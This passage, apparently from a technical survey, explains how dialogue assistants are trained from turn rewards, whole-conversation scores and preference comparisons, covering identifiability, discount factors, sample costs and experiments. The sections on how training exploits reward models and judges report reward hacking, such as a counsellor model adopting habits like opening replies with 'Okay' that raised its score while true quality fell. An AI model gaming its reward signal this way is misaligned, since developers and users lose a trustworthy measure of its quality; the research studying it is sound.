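The frequency of judges' mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the exponential link with a temperature of 10, people choose the win over the safe result 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71.1% of the time if it is worth 9. They choose the safe result over the loss 73.1% of the time. The gamble is therefore worth taking exactly when people choose the win over the safe result more often than they choose the safe result over the loss. If the developer knows the temperature, about 1,400 judgements between the win and the safe result would usually be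 enough to tell whether the gamble is worth taking. At a temperature of 1, judges would wrongly reject the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if it is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. These rates still differ, but hardly any developer could collect enough comparisons to measure them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that comparisons with exponential-link errors reveal the sizes of rewards, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. They stress that this depends on the exact form of the errors. For example, a judge who reverses 10% of answers at random would choose the win 90% of the time whether it was worth 9 or 11. Majority votes from a large panel also reveal little beyond the order, because the majority is almost never wrong. A developer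 with several judgements per pair should therefore store the share of votes as a soft label, not just the winner.

Another option is to have people compare distributions of outcomes instead of single outcomes. Skalse and colleagues show that even error-free preferences are then informative enough to settle what comparisons of single outcomes leave undetermined. For dialogue, this could mean showing judges ten conversations from each of two assistants and asking which assistant they would rather use.

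The problem can arise even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose an assistant can hand a difficult user to a human colleague, with a reward of −3, or ask two tedious questions and resolve the user's issue itself. Asking the questions is better if each has a reward of −1 (−2 in total against −3), but the handover is better if each has a reward of −2 (−3 against −4). Error-free comparisons of single turns can't distinguish these cases, because a single question beats a handover in both. Comparing two-turn segments would help here, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a longer task with the same problem for any fixed segment length.

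### What the regret theorem proves

Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on regret are identifiable. Their proof uses the fact that a segment has a regret of 0 if all its choices are optimal and more than 0 otherwise. The segments that judges rank highest are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and together they show which replies are optimal in each situation. Any rewards that reproduce the ranking must put the same segments at the top, and therefore have the same optimal policies.

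In the gamble, a judge of this sort rates the decision and ignores its outcome. If the win is worth 11, she prefers the risky choice even when it loses, and if the win is worth 9, she prefers the safe choice even to a win, so her labels differ between the two cases, as they need to. The version of regret that includes luck fails on the gamble, just as summed reward does. A constant shift is not a problem either, because a shift that changes the best replies also changes the regret of the segments.

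The theorem asks little of the judges' consistency. They must choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when regret is equal, and they may or may not make mistakes beyond that. It asks a lot in other respects:

- people really do judge by regret, so they can recognise the best reply when they see it
- they label every possible pair of segments infinitely many times
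- the developer can search all reward functions and discount factors, and calculate regret exactly for each

Nobody training a dialogue system can meet the last two conditions. The guarantee is also limited to the best policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to seek rewards that also rank mediocre policies correctly.

An experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the choice between regret and summed reward by simulating preferences between full trajectories with the same start and end, for which the two models agree. But this made it harder to work out which steps deserved the credit.

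### Choosing a discount factor

The discount factor γ has no effect on comparisons of single replies, so every value of γ fits the labels equally well. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known work on tuning language models uses such comparisons.

The choice of γ still affects behaviour. In the station example, the assistant should answer directly if γ is below 0.71 and ask which station the user means if γ is higher.

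Researchers mostly choose whichever γ makes training work. Feng and colleagues, for example, set it to 0 to avoid a second network, which they had found could make training unstable.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared several reward schemes on eight simulated tasks, including booking travel, persuading someone and guessing what the user has in mind. Their training method makes eight attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They varied how to score a whole attempt and how to share credit among its turns. These are average test scores for two sizes of model:

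| Credit for each turn | Score for the whole attempt | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Discounted later rewards | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Own reward, rescaled | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |

Discounting the whole attempt's score raised the result by about 0.06 for both models, although the test used undiscounted totals for most tasks. A discounted score favours attempts that make progress early. How the credit was shared among turns mattered less, and equal shares did best. All the discounted runs used γ = 0.8, so other values might do better.

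Qian and colleagues also found that training collapsed when they credited each turn only with its own unaltered reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. In the guessing game, a question that narrows the possibilities earns no reward when it is asked. Feng and colleagues probably avoided this collapse because their network assigns a fitted reward to every turn, so a useful question can be rewarded immediately.

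Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors. On each turn the model writes a program, sees the test results and tries again. A program scores 0 if it is wrong, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version. Crediting each turn with only its own score gave no credit to early failures that led to fast programs later, while giving every turn the best score in the sequence did not reflect what each had contributed.

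The team therefore credited each turn with its own score plus discounted later scores. Suppose a faulty program is followed on the next turn by one that scores 1.3. The faulty program gets 0.52 with γ = 0.4 and 1.04 with γ = 0.8. The team tried both values, and also the highest discounted score in place of the sum. The sum with γ = 0.4 did worse on the first turn but improved most over eight turns, while the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. For the final training run, they used the sum with γ = 0.4 and four turns.

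At γ = 0.4, a score three turns later counts for only 6% of its full value. That may suit programming, where each attempt builds on the one before and gets its own score. A hotel assistant's first question may not prove useful until the booking, so 0.4 would be a strange default for dialogue. None of these values measures how much users care about waiting. To measure that, the developer needs judges to compare dialogues in which the same good turn comes early in one and late in the other.

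### How much of the reward comparisons can recover

To judge whether data reveal enough about a reward function, Skalse and colleagues group reward functions by the labels they would produce and by the policy they would lead to. The data can't separate rewards that would produce the same labels, but they are sufficient if those rewards always lead to the same policy, because the application then doesn't need to separate them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to comparisons that involve several objectives.

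If judges follow the exponential link, and the developer knows γ and has unlimited data, comparisons of every possible fragment, including empty ones, determine the reward of every turn that can occur. Comparing one turn with no turn would be an odd question to put to an annotator, but it would give the turn's reward directly. If people preferred having the turn 73% of the time, its reward would be 1.

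Comparisons of complete dialogues reveal less, because credit can move between turns without changing any comparison. Let Φ assign a number to each situation, with the same number for every starting situation and 0 for a finished dialogue. Replace each reward with

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Potential shaping adds a bonus to each turn's reward for the situation the turn leads to, then subtracts it from the next turn's reward, so every return changes by the same amount. In the hotel dialogue with γ = 1, suppose Φ is 4 after the first turn and 0 elsewhere. The rewards −1, −1 and 9 become 3, −5 and 9, which still add up to 7. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, provided the developer trains with the same γ.

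The proviso fails when γ = 0 in training. An assistant trained only on immediate reward would learn to favor the first turn if its reward were 3 and to avoid it if its reward were −1. Rewards fitted to undiscounted totals, as in the work of Feng and colleagues, are therefore ambiguous in a way that affects what such an assistant learns. Their reward network doesn't take the full conversation as input, which rules out some of these shifts and may be one reason the method worked anyway.

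Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced them. Error-free comparisons are the exception when outcomes involve chance, as in the gamble. Using the rewards in a new environment is much riskier. In the hotel example, offering a room earned 9 if the user accepted and −11 if not, which averages 5 when four in five accept. A reward of 5 in both cases has the same average, so data that depend only on action values are the same under either set of rewards. If only half of a new group of users accept, the true average drops to −1, while the alternative rewards still give 5.

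Regret is calculated from action values, so this weakness also applies to regret-based preferences. A reward function learned with cooperative simulated users may be badly wrong for real users, even if it fits every label. All these results also assume that the developer has the right model of the judges, an assumption that Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely to hold perfectly.

### The price of one label per conversation

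Real data sets are finite, so it also matters how many more dialogues a developer needs when each has one overall label instead of a reward per turn. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this increase is only polynomial in the number of turns, provided that the data cover the situations the new policy will meet and the replies it will give. Earlier analyses required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is far more demanding because differences between policies multiply across turns. For example, if a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give certain replies on each of ten turns, a complete sequence of those replies becomes 1,024 times as common.

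This is less reassuring for dialogue than it sounds, because the improvement depends on different paths leading to the same situation. When the situation is the entire conversation so far, different paths never lead to the same one, so covering the last situation means covering the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that generate text token by token. The better result can help a booking assistant if a short record of the user's requirements is enough to predict the rewards and what happens next.

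For Bradley–Terry preferences, their bound on the error also contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is 7.4 for V = 1 and about 22,000 for V = 5. These are worst cases, but they reflect a real problem. When one dialogue is far better than the other, nearly every judge picks it, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many extra dialogues are needed when turn rewards are missing. With H turns, the number needed in the worst case grows as H⁴, while the known minimum with a reward for every turn grows as H³. For ten-turn dialogues, the difference is roughly a factor of ten. The number grows with length in the same way whether the data are preferences between dialogues or numerical totals,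 apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

Ren and Xie prove that if the label records only whether every turn succeeded, the number of dialogues needed can double with each extra turn. Suppose each turn offers two replies, one of them right, and the recorded assistant picks at random. A ten-turn dialogue is perfect about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-turn dialogue about once in a million, and the failures don't show which turn went wrong. Partial credit, like CASPI's soft success, lets the developer learn something from the failures.

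*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant that chooses its own experiments can learn efficiently from overall labels, including preferences. But the paper also constructs two-step tasks where the data needed grow exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function, although learning is easy with a reward for each step. It also shows that fitting the reward model first and then using it to decide what to try next can fail completely, because the assistant may keep collecting data that never correct the model's errors. The paper's algorithm instead estimates rewards and values together.

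Labelling parts of a dialogue is a compromise between labelling the whole dialogue and labelling every turn. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analyse thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels whose probability is the logistic function of the sum of a segment's rewards. If a trajectory has ten steps with rewards between −1 and 1, their bound on the total shortfall in reward during learning contains a factor of e⁵, or 148, with one label per trajectory. The factor falls to 12 with two labels and 2.7 with five. Splitting the trajectory helps because large totals lie on the flat part of the logistic curve, where almost every label is the same. It hardly helps when the labels are numerical sums.

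This affects comparisons less than it affects thumbs-up labels, because judges still disagree about which of two dialogues is better when both have large but similar returns. Pairing dialogues of similar quality is therefore an easy alternative to cutting them up, and judges don't have to guess how an unfinished conversation will end.

### Testing whether the ambiguity matters

To find out whether these gaps affect a particular assistant, a developer can start by checking the dialogue lengths in the comparison data. If the two dialogues in every pair are the same length, the data can't determine the constant under the exponential link. The developer can address this by collecting some pairs in which one assistant finishes the same job in fewer turns, and checking that the fitted rewards predict those judgements too.

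Next, the developer can retrain the policy twice, once with a small constant added to every turn reward and once with it subtracted. A sensible constant is a fraction of the typical difference in reward between a good turn and a poor one. If the assistant starts to stall or end conversations abruptly, its behaviour depends on the constant. If the loss on held-out comparisons is the same for every constant, the comparisons don't determine it, and the developer has to set the value of an extra turn deliberately, for example from how often users abandon long conversations.

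The discount factor should be tested in the same way. Training with γ at 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 and counting clarifying questions would show whether the assistant asks them because they help or only because of the setting. If the comparisons cover only single replies, the preference loss doesn't determine which of these policies is better, so people have to compare complete conversations from each. If retraining is too expensive, the developer can rescore recorded dialogues under each setting and see whether their ranking changes. Rescoring misses behaviour that appears only during training, such as learning never to make the booking.

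## Comparing dialogue systems trained on each signal

A fair comparison would train the same dialogue system several times, changing only the signal. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this, with one task where the developer knows the reward and another where only preferences exist. In both tasks, the system holds two complete conversations from the same starting point and gets a signal when they end. A second network estimates the value of each point in the conversation, so training can credit individual turns.

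### Selling cars

A dealer tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. Both are language models with 770 million parameters. Another model extracts the sale price from the finished conversation. Nothing before the sale earns a reward, so the price is also the return. The Bradley–Terry model converts the prices of two conversations into a preference between them, which makes this a return-based preference model.

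The table gives the average sale price over five runs, with 95% intervals of 0.3 or less on either side.

| Source of the signal | Dealer trained on a price or score | Dealer trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| True prices, available throughout training | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Model fitted beforehand to preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

In the top row, one dealer learned from the price itself, and the other from the probability that a judge who cares only about price would prefer one conversation to another. Converting prices into preferences lowered the price by 1.3, or about 2%. Shani and colleagues treat the two results as equally good, although the gap is larger than the intervals. The dealers also had slightly different goals, since the first maximised its average price and the second its chance of getting the better price of the two.

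In the bottom row, both dealers learned from preferences that Shani and colleagues computed from prices. One used a direct reward model, which scores each conversation separately, and the other used a general preference model. The general preference model was 5.4 ahead. Circular preferences can't explain the gap, because preferences computed from prices are never circular. Shani and colleagues suggest that the general preference model generalises better, perhaps because it depends less on which policy produced the data.

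The scale of the summed rewards is another possible explanation. If the sums entered the formula in the units used in the table, a difference of 5 would give a preference probability of σ(5) = 0.993. Labels this close to certain show which dialogue had the higher sum but give little information about how much higher it was. Training a system to maximise its average score requires the size of these differences, while training it to win comparisons mostly requires the order.

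The dealer's result fell from 58.4 to 53.2 when it was trained on a reward model fitted to preferences instead of the true reward. For the preference-trained dealers, the result unexpectedly rose from 57.1 to 58.6 when a model imitating the true preferences replaced the true preferences themselves. Tuning or chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the 1.3 difference in the top row is weak evidence too. Because only the sale earns a reward, the experiment doesn't test summing or discounting turn rewards.

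### Teaching a topic

In the other task, a teacher explains a subject such as photosynthesis or the Cold War to a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, which the teacher doesn't know, and may become anxious or rude if the teacher ignores it. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model of the time, wrote example conversations, which the team used to train smaller models to play the teacher and the student. Gemini then compared pairs of complete conversations. The team instructed it to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching that encourages questions, and to consider more than whether the student had understood the topic.

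For the single-turn baselines, the team sampled two different teacher replies at each turn. In one version, Gemini read the conversation so far and judged which reply would lead to a better interaction. In the other, the simulation continued the conversation from both replies, and Gemini compared the two finished conversations. The team then trained teachers on these labels one turn at a time.

The final comparison used 1,000 conversations per method, with Gemini as the judge. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the first-named method won. Imitation is the teacher before any reward or preference training. In the single-turn method, Gemini judged replies without being shown what followed.

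| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn reward model over imitation | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Whole-conversation reward model over imitation | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Whole-conversation over single-turn reward model | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| General preference model over whole-conversation reward model | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The larger teacher won 82% of the comparisons, but the smaller one won only 55%. With the larger model, single-turn training gained less over imitation, while whole-conversation training gained more. Two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether the gap between the two methods would keep growing with size.

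Shani and colleagues give three reasons why single-turn labels did worse. First, predicting how one reply will affect a whole conversation is hard, so the labels are often wrong. Second, even a correct estimate goes out of date as the teacher changes during training. Third, two replies at the same point share the same history, so comparing them never shows whether a different approach from the start would have been better.

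A separate test supports the second and third reasons more than the first. It used three training runs per method and a smaller judge, which the team had checked against Gemini. The reward-model teacher trained on labels from played-out conversations won only 48.5% of comparisons with the one trained on guesses about the future, so wrong guesses were probably not the main problem. The whole-conversation teacher beat both about 60% of the time. Simulated continuations worked much better for the clarifying questions in Google searches, where one question and its answer settled the result.

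The general preference model and the whole-conversation reward model had nearly the same training procedure, so the 86% is mainly due to the signal. The reward model learned to score conversations from the original teacher's conversations and was then kept fixed, while the general preference model compared the current teacher's conversations with each other. In the best version, a blend of the current and original teachers held the conversations. Shani and colleagues think this helped because a trained teacher becomes predictable, and two nearly identical conversations have few differences to compare. They also tuned the strength of the blend, a setting that the reward-model method doesn't have.

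These results measure how well each teacher matched the preferences of Gemini, which produced both the training labels and the final verdicts. Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and say the task's goal is agreement with Gemini rather than with people. No human supplied a label, both models were small, and the students were simulated. None of the teachers learned from turn rewards fitted to comparisons of whole dialogues, so the experiment doesn't show how that method would have ranked.

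### Training on the system's own conversations

*Regressing the Relative Future* tests larger models and helps to explain why whole-conversation training works. In it, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduce REFUEL, which trains an assistant in four steps:

1. The current assistant talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies at that turn.
3. Both conversations continue to the end, and a reward model scores each one as a whole.
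4. Training adjusts the assistant so that the change in the relative odds of the two replies matches the difference in the scores.

With R and R′ for the two scores and y and y′ for the two replies, the target is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right)=R-R'$$

where η controls the size of each update. In the hotel example, asking about parking had an action value of 5 and offering a room straight away had 4. The average difference is 1, so with η = 1 training would multiply the odds of asking, relative to offering, by e, or about 2.7. A single pair of conversations can be far from this average. Depending on whether the two simulated users accept, the difference is −1, 19 or −21. The method therefore needs many pairs, but it doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

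Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B as the user. GPT-4 then compared the result with the original model after each turn, over 500 test conversations. Several baselines used the same update rule on different data, which separates two ingredients of the method. These are average win rates over the five turns:

| Conversation before the trained reply | Training on the last reply only | Training on any reply, scored by the finished conversation |
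|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Produced by the current assistant | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each ingredient adds two or three points. An assistant trained only on recorded conversations never learns from conversations shaped by its own earlier replies, and its results get worse as a conversation goes on. With recorded histories and last-reply training, the win rate fell from 60.0% on the first turn to 48.4% on the fifth. With REFUEL, it rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. The REFUEL-trained model also had a higher win rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama on turns four and five, but a lower one on the first three. With 500 conversations, each turn's win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the trend over turns is more convincing than the gap on any single turn.

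The pattern in the table did not hold in a second test, in which the user's questions came from existing dialogues and didn't respond to the assistant. On the same set of reasoning prompts, training on scores of finished conversations that continued recorded histories made the assistant much worse than the original, with a win rate of 34.4%. REFUEL won 79.6%, and last-reply training on the assistant's own histories won 73.4%. Training that looks ahead to later turns therefore seems safe only when it uses the assistant's own conversations.

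*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) replaced the reward model with automatic checks that run the assistant's output, and modelled its simulated users on real people's histories. Training without the multi-turn conversations lowered the average score from 34.0 to 28.2, mostly because the score on a multi-turn programming test fell from 43.2 to 29.2. The result shows that the benefit of multi-turn training doesn't depend on a language model's judgment of quality, though it isn't surprising that the benefit was largest on a multi-turn test.

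### Experiments with human labels

The missing human labels are a serious gap, because language models may be worse at judging whole conversations than single replies. In *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), people rated conversations that mix text and images. They rated each turn for qualities such as coherence and image quality, then rated the whole conversation for others, such as whether it completed the task. Language models agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and images make the task harder, but the teaching task also relied on a language model, Gemini, to judge whole conversations.

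Chen and colleagues also found that models trained on turn-level labels predicted human preferences better than models trained on conversation-level labels. This is compatible with the teaching experiment, because a signal that is easy to learn can still lead to short-sighted replies. Chen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts judgements, whereas Shani and colleagues measured how good a dialogue system becomes.

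No experiment described here compares a system trained on turn rewards inferred from human comparisons with one trained on a direct reward model. The closest is the video-call study, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, which tested a system whose turn rewards only had to add up to a person's rating. Crowd workers almost never chose this system. They called 69% of its replies sensible, compared with 94% for the untrained model and 95% for a system whose rewards also took account of facial expressions. On a separate set of emotional-support conversations, they picked the first system as one they would talk to again 12% of the time, the untrained model 17% and the system that used facial expressions 40%.

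This is a reason to avoid fitting turn rewards with too little data, but it does not prove that the approach fails. Fitting them would be much easier for a booking dialogue with five turns than for a video call with about 159.

The user studies of CollabLLM and the shopping assistant don't fill the gap either, because neither pits summed turn rewards against a single score.

### How training exploits a reward model

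Training reinforces whatever responses raise the reward signal, including those the signal mistakenly scores highly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor. Their direct reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. As an outside check, they used MindEval, a test in which a language model plays 50 patients over ten turns each and rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

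The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by the end. Replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. More than 90% of the final replies had at least one of 20 bad habits the team had identified, such as asking several questions at once or explaining a technique nobody had asked about. None of these habits is terrible in a single reply, which may be why a reward model that scores one reply at a time didn't detect the problem.

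Baldo and colleagues then tried multi-turn training, so that the reward model could penalize repetition across replies, such as beginning every one with "Okay". The counsellor wrote up to four replies in conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and the average of these scores was the reward for the whole conversation. Much as before, the MindEval rating improved at first and then declined while the reward-model score kept rising, and some of the same habits returned.

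Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to using a direct reward model's scores as turn rewards. Averaging the scores removes the bias towards long conversations, but it doesn't remove an error that the reward model makes on every turn, because the average contains the same error.

The team also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 more that targeted the bad habits. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the counsellor exploited the new version too, mostly through different habits. As with the assistants tested on Arena Hard, the reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how useful it was for training.

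Adding penalties during training worked better. Every five training steps, a language model read a sample of recent replies, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for any it found. Each penalty that applied to a reply lowered its reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the single-turn counsellor reached a MindEval rating of 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The rating also stayed high in the multi-turn run. The same language model wrote the penalties, played the patients and gave the ratings. Two other models rated the same conversations and also put the penalised counsellor ahead, but no psychologist judged the final counsellors.

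REFUEL's second test shows a milder version of the problem. On the reasoning prompts, the method with the highest reward-model score (0.93) won 70.4% of GPT-4's comparisons, while REFUEL scored 0.87 and won 79.6%. The higher-scoring method had also moved much further from the original model, which usually creates more opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### How training exploits other signals

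General preference models also have flaws that optimisation can exploit, so a more powerful optimisation method is an advantage only if the signal is good. When Shani and colleagues trained teachers on single-turn labels, the general preference method won only 37% of comparisons with the reward-model method, although it had won most of them when trained on whole conversations. They think the single-turn preference model was inaccurate and that the general preference method followed it faithfully, while the reward-model method stayed closer to the original teacher.

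Training a dialogue model on scores from a language model judge can produce poor results. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training models to write the next line of everyday conversations as a person would. Models trained on a judge's scores learned to write long replies that spelled out their reasoning, which the judge rewarded. Two people then compared the models' replies with what the human speakers had really said, without knowing which was which, and the models didn't win a single comparison. Real human lines are hard to beat, but the result is still striking because the models' training scores had risen.

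Rewards tied to outcomes are usually harder to exploit. A program that runs the code or checks whether the right hotel is booked is unaffected by how the assistant phrased its replies. Baldo and colleagues note that developers can train on such checks for much longer than on preference models. The gains in *Aligning Autoresearch* relied partly on checks of this kind.

But an outcome reward covers only the outcome it measures. CASPI's greedy and cautious agents did well on task completion while annoying users, and a car dealer trained only on the sale price isn't rewarded for being honest about the car. Rewarding another outcome as well can fix a particular problem. For example, a reward for correct answers alone would never teach a model to admit that part of a question is missing. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) gives a model a question one piece per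 turn and sometimes withholds a piece. It rewards the model for a correct answer if all the pieces arrive, and for declining to answer if they don't.

Developers can also combine outcome checks with judgements of quality. The customer-service assistant in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) is rewarded with a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as dialogue quality, following company policy and using tools correctly. It loses 1 point for an invented fact and up to 1 for excessive length. Penalties like these work for problems that developers can foresee, but few would have foreseen the need to penalise "Okay".

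### What each signal costs

Once the rewards exist, computing preferences from them requires no annotators. The price dealer needed one model call per conversation to extract the price, whereas a scheme that scores every turn needs one call per turn. Most of the effort goes into designing rewards that developers can trust, which they have to repeat whenever the task changes.

For human comparisons, reading takes most of the time if the conversations are long. The video calls averaged about 2,840 words, and the short synthetic chats that the same study used as a second test averaged about 120. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, the annotator would need these times before making any decision:

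| What the annotator compares | Short chat | Video call | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole conversations | 1 minute | 24 minutes | 1 |
| Two final replies to the same conversation | 35 seconds | 12 minutes | 1 |
| Two replies each time the system speaks | 45 seconds | 18 minutes | About 4 or 80 |

Comparing replies throughout a conversation takes by far the least time per label, around 12 seconds, because the annotator reads the history only once. But the labels are less informative about strategy, which was the weakness of single-turn training in the teaching task. Chen and colleagues had annotators rate the turns and then the whole conversation, so one reading produced both kinds of label. Anyone already collecting turn-level labels can add a judgment of the whole conversation with little extra effort.

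Live comparisons have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Lambert explains that the conversation normally continues from the reply the annotator chose, so the developer has to keep a model running while people work. The person who writes the user's messages usually has to judge the replies as well, since waiting for someone else would interrupt the conversation. Having one person do both could favour flattery, because people may prefer replies that agree with what they have just written.

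Fitting turn rewards to whole-dialogue comparisons costs the same per label as training a whole-conversation reward model. But Ren and Xie estimate that, in the worst case, learning turn rewards this way takes roughly ten times as many ten-turn dialogues as when every turn already has a reward.

Simulation adds computation to every training run. An assistant that learns from recorded histories needs only two new replies per comparison. REFUEL chooses the conversation length and turn at random, so a comparison takes five assistant replies on average, plus three user messages from a model nearly nine times as large as the assistant. The counsellor's single-turn run used 512 replies per step for 200 steps, or about 100,000 replies. A multi-turn run of the same size would need up to 410,000 replies, each with its own reward-model score, and up to 307,000 messages from simulated patients. Human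 labels can be reused for several runs, at least until the assistant has changed so much that the reward model no longer scores its replies accurately.

The training method also affects how much computation is needed. Shani and colleagues ran their experiments on 16 of Google's specialised chips. At about ten seconds per step, their 50,000 steps take nearly six days, even though their largest model had only 3 billion parameters. Part of the computation goes to a second network that estimates values. Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL to avoid this network, and left standard methods that need one out of their comparison because they considered them impractical for multi-turn training at this scale.
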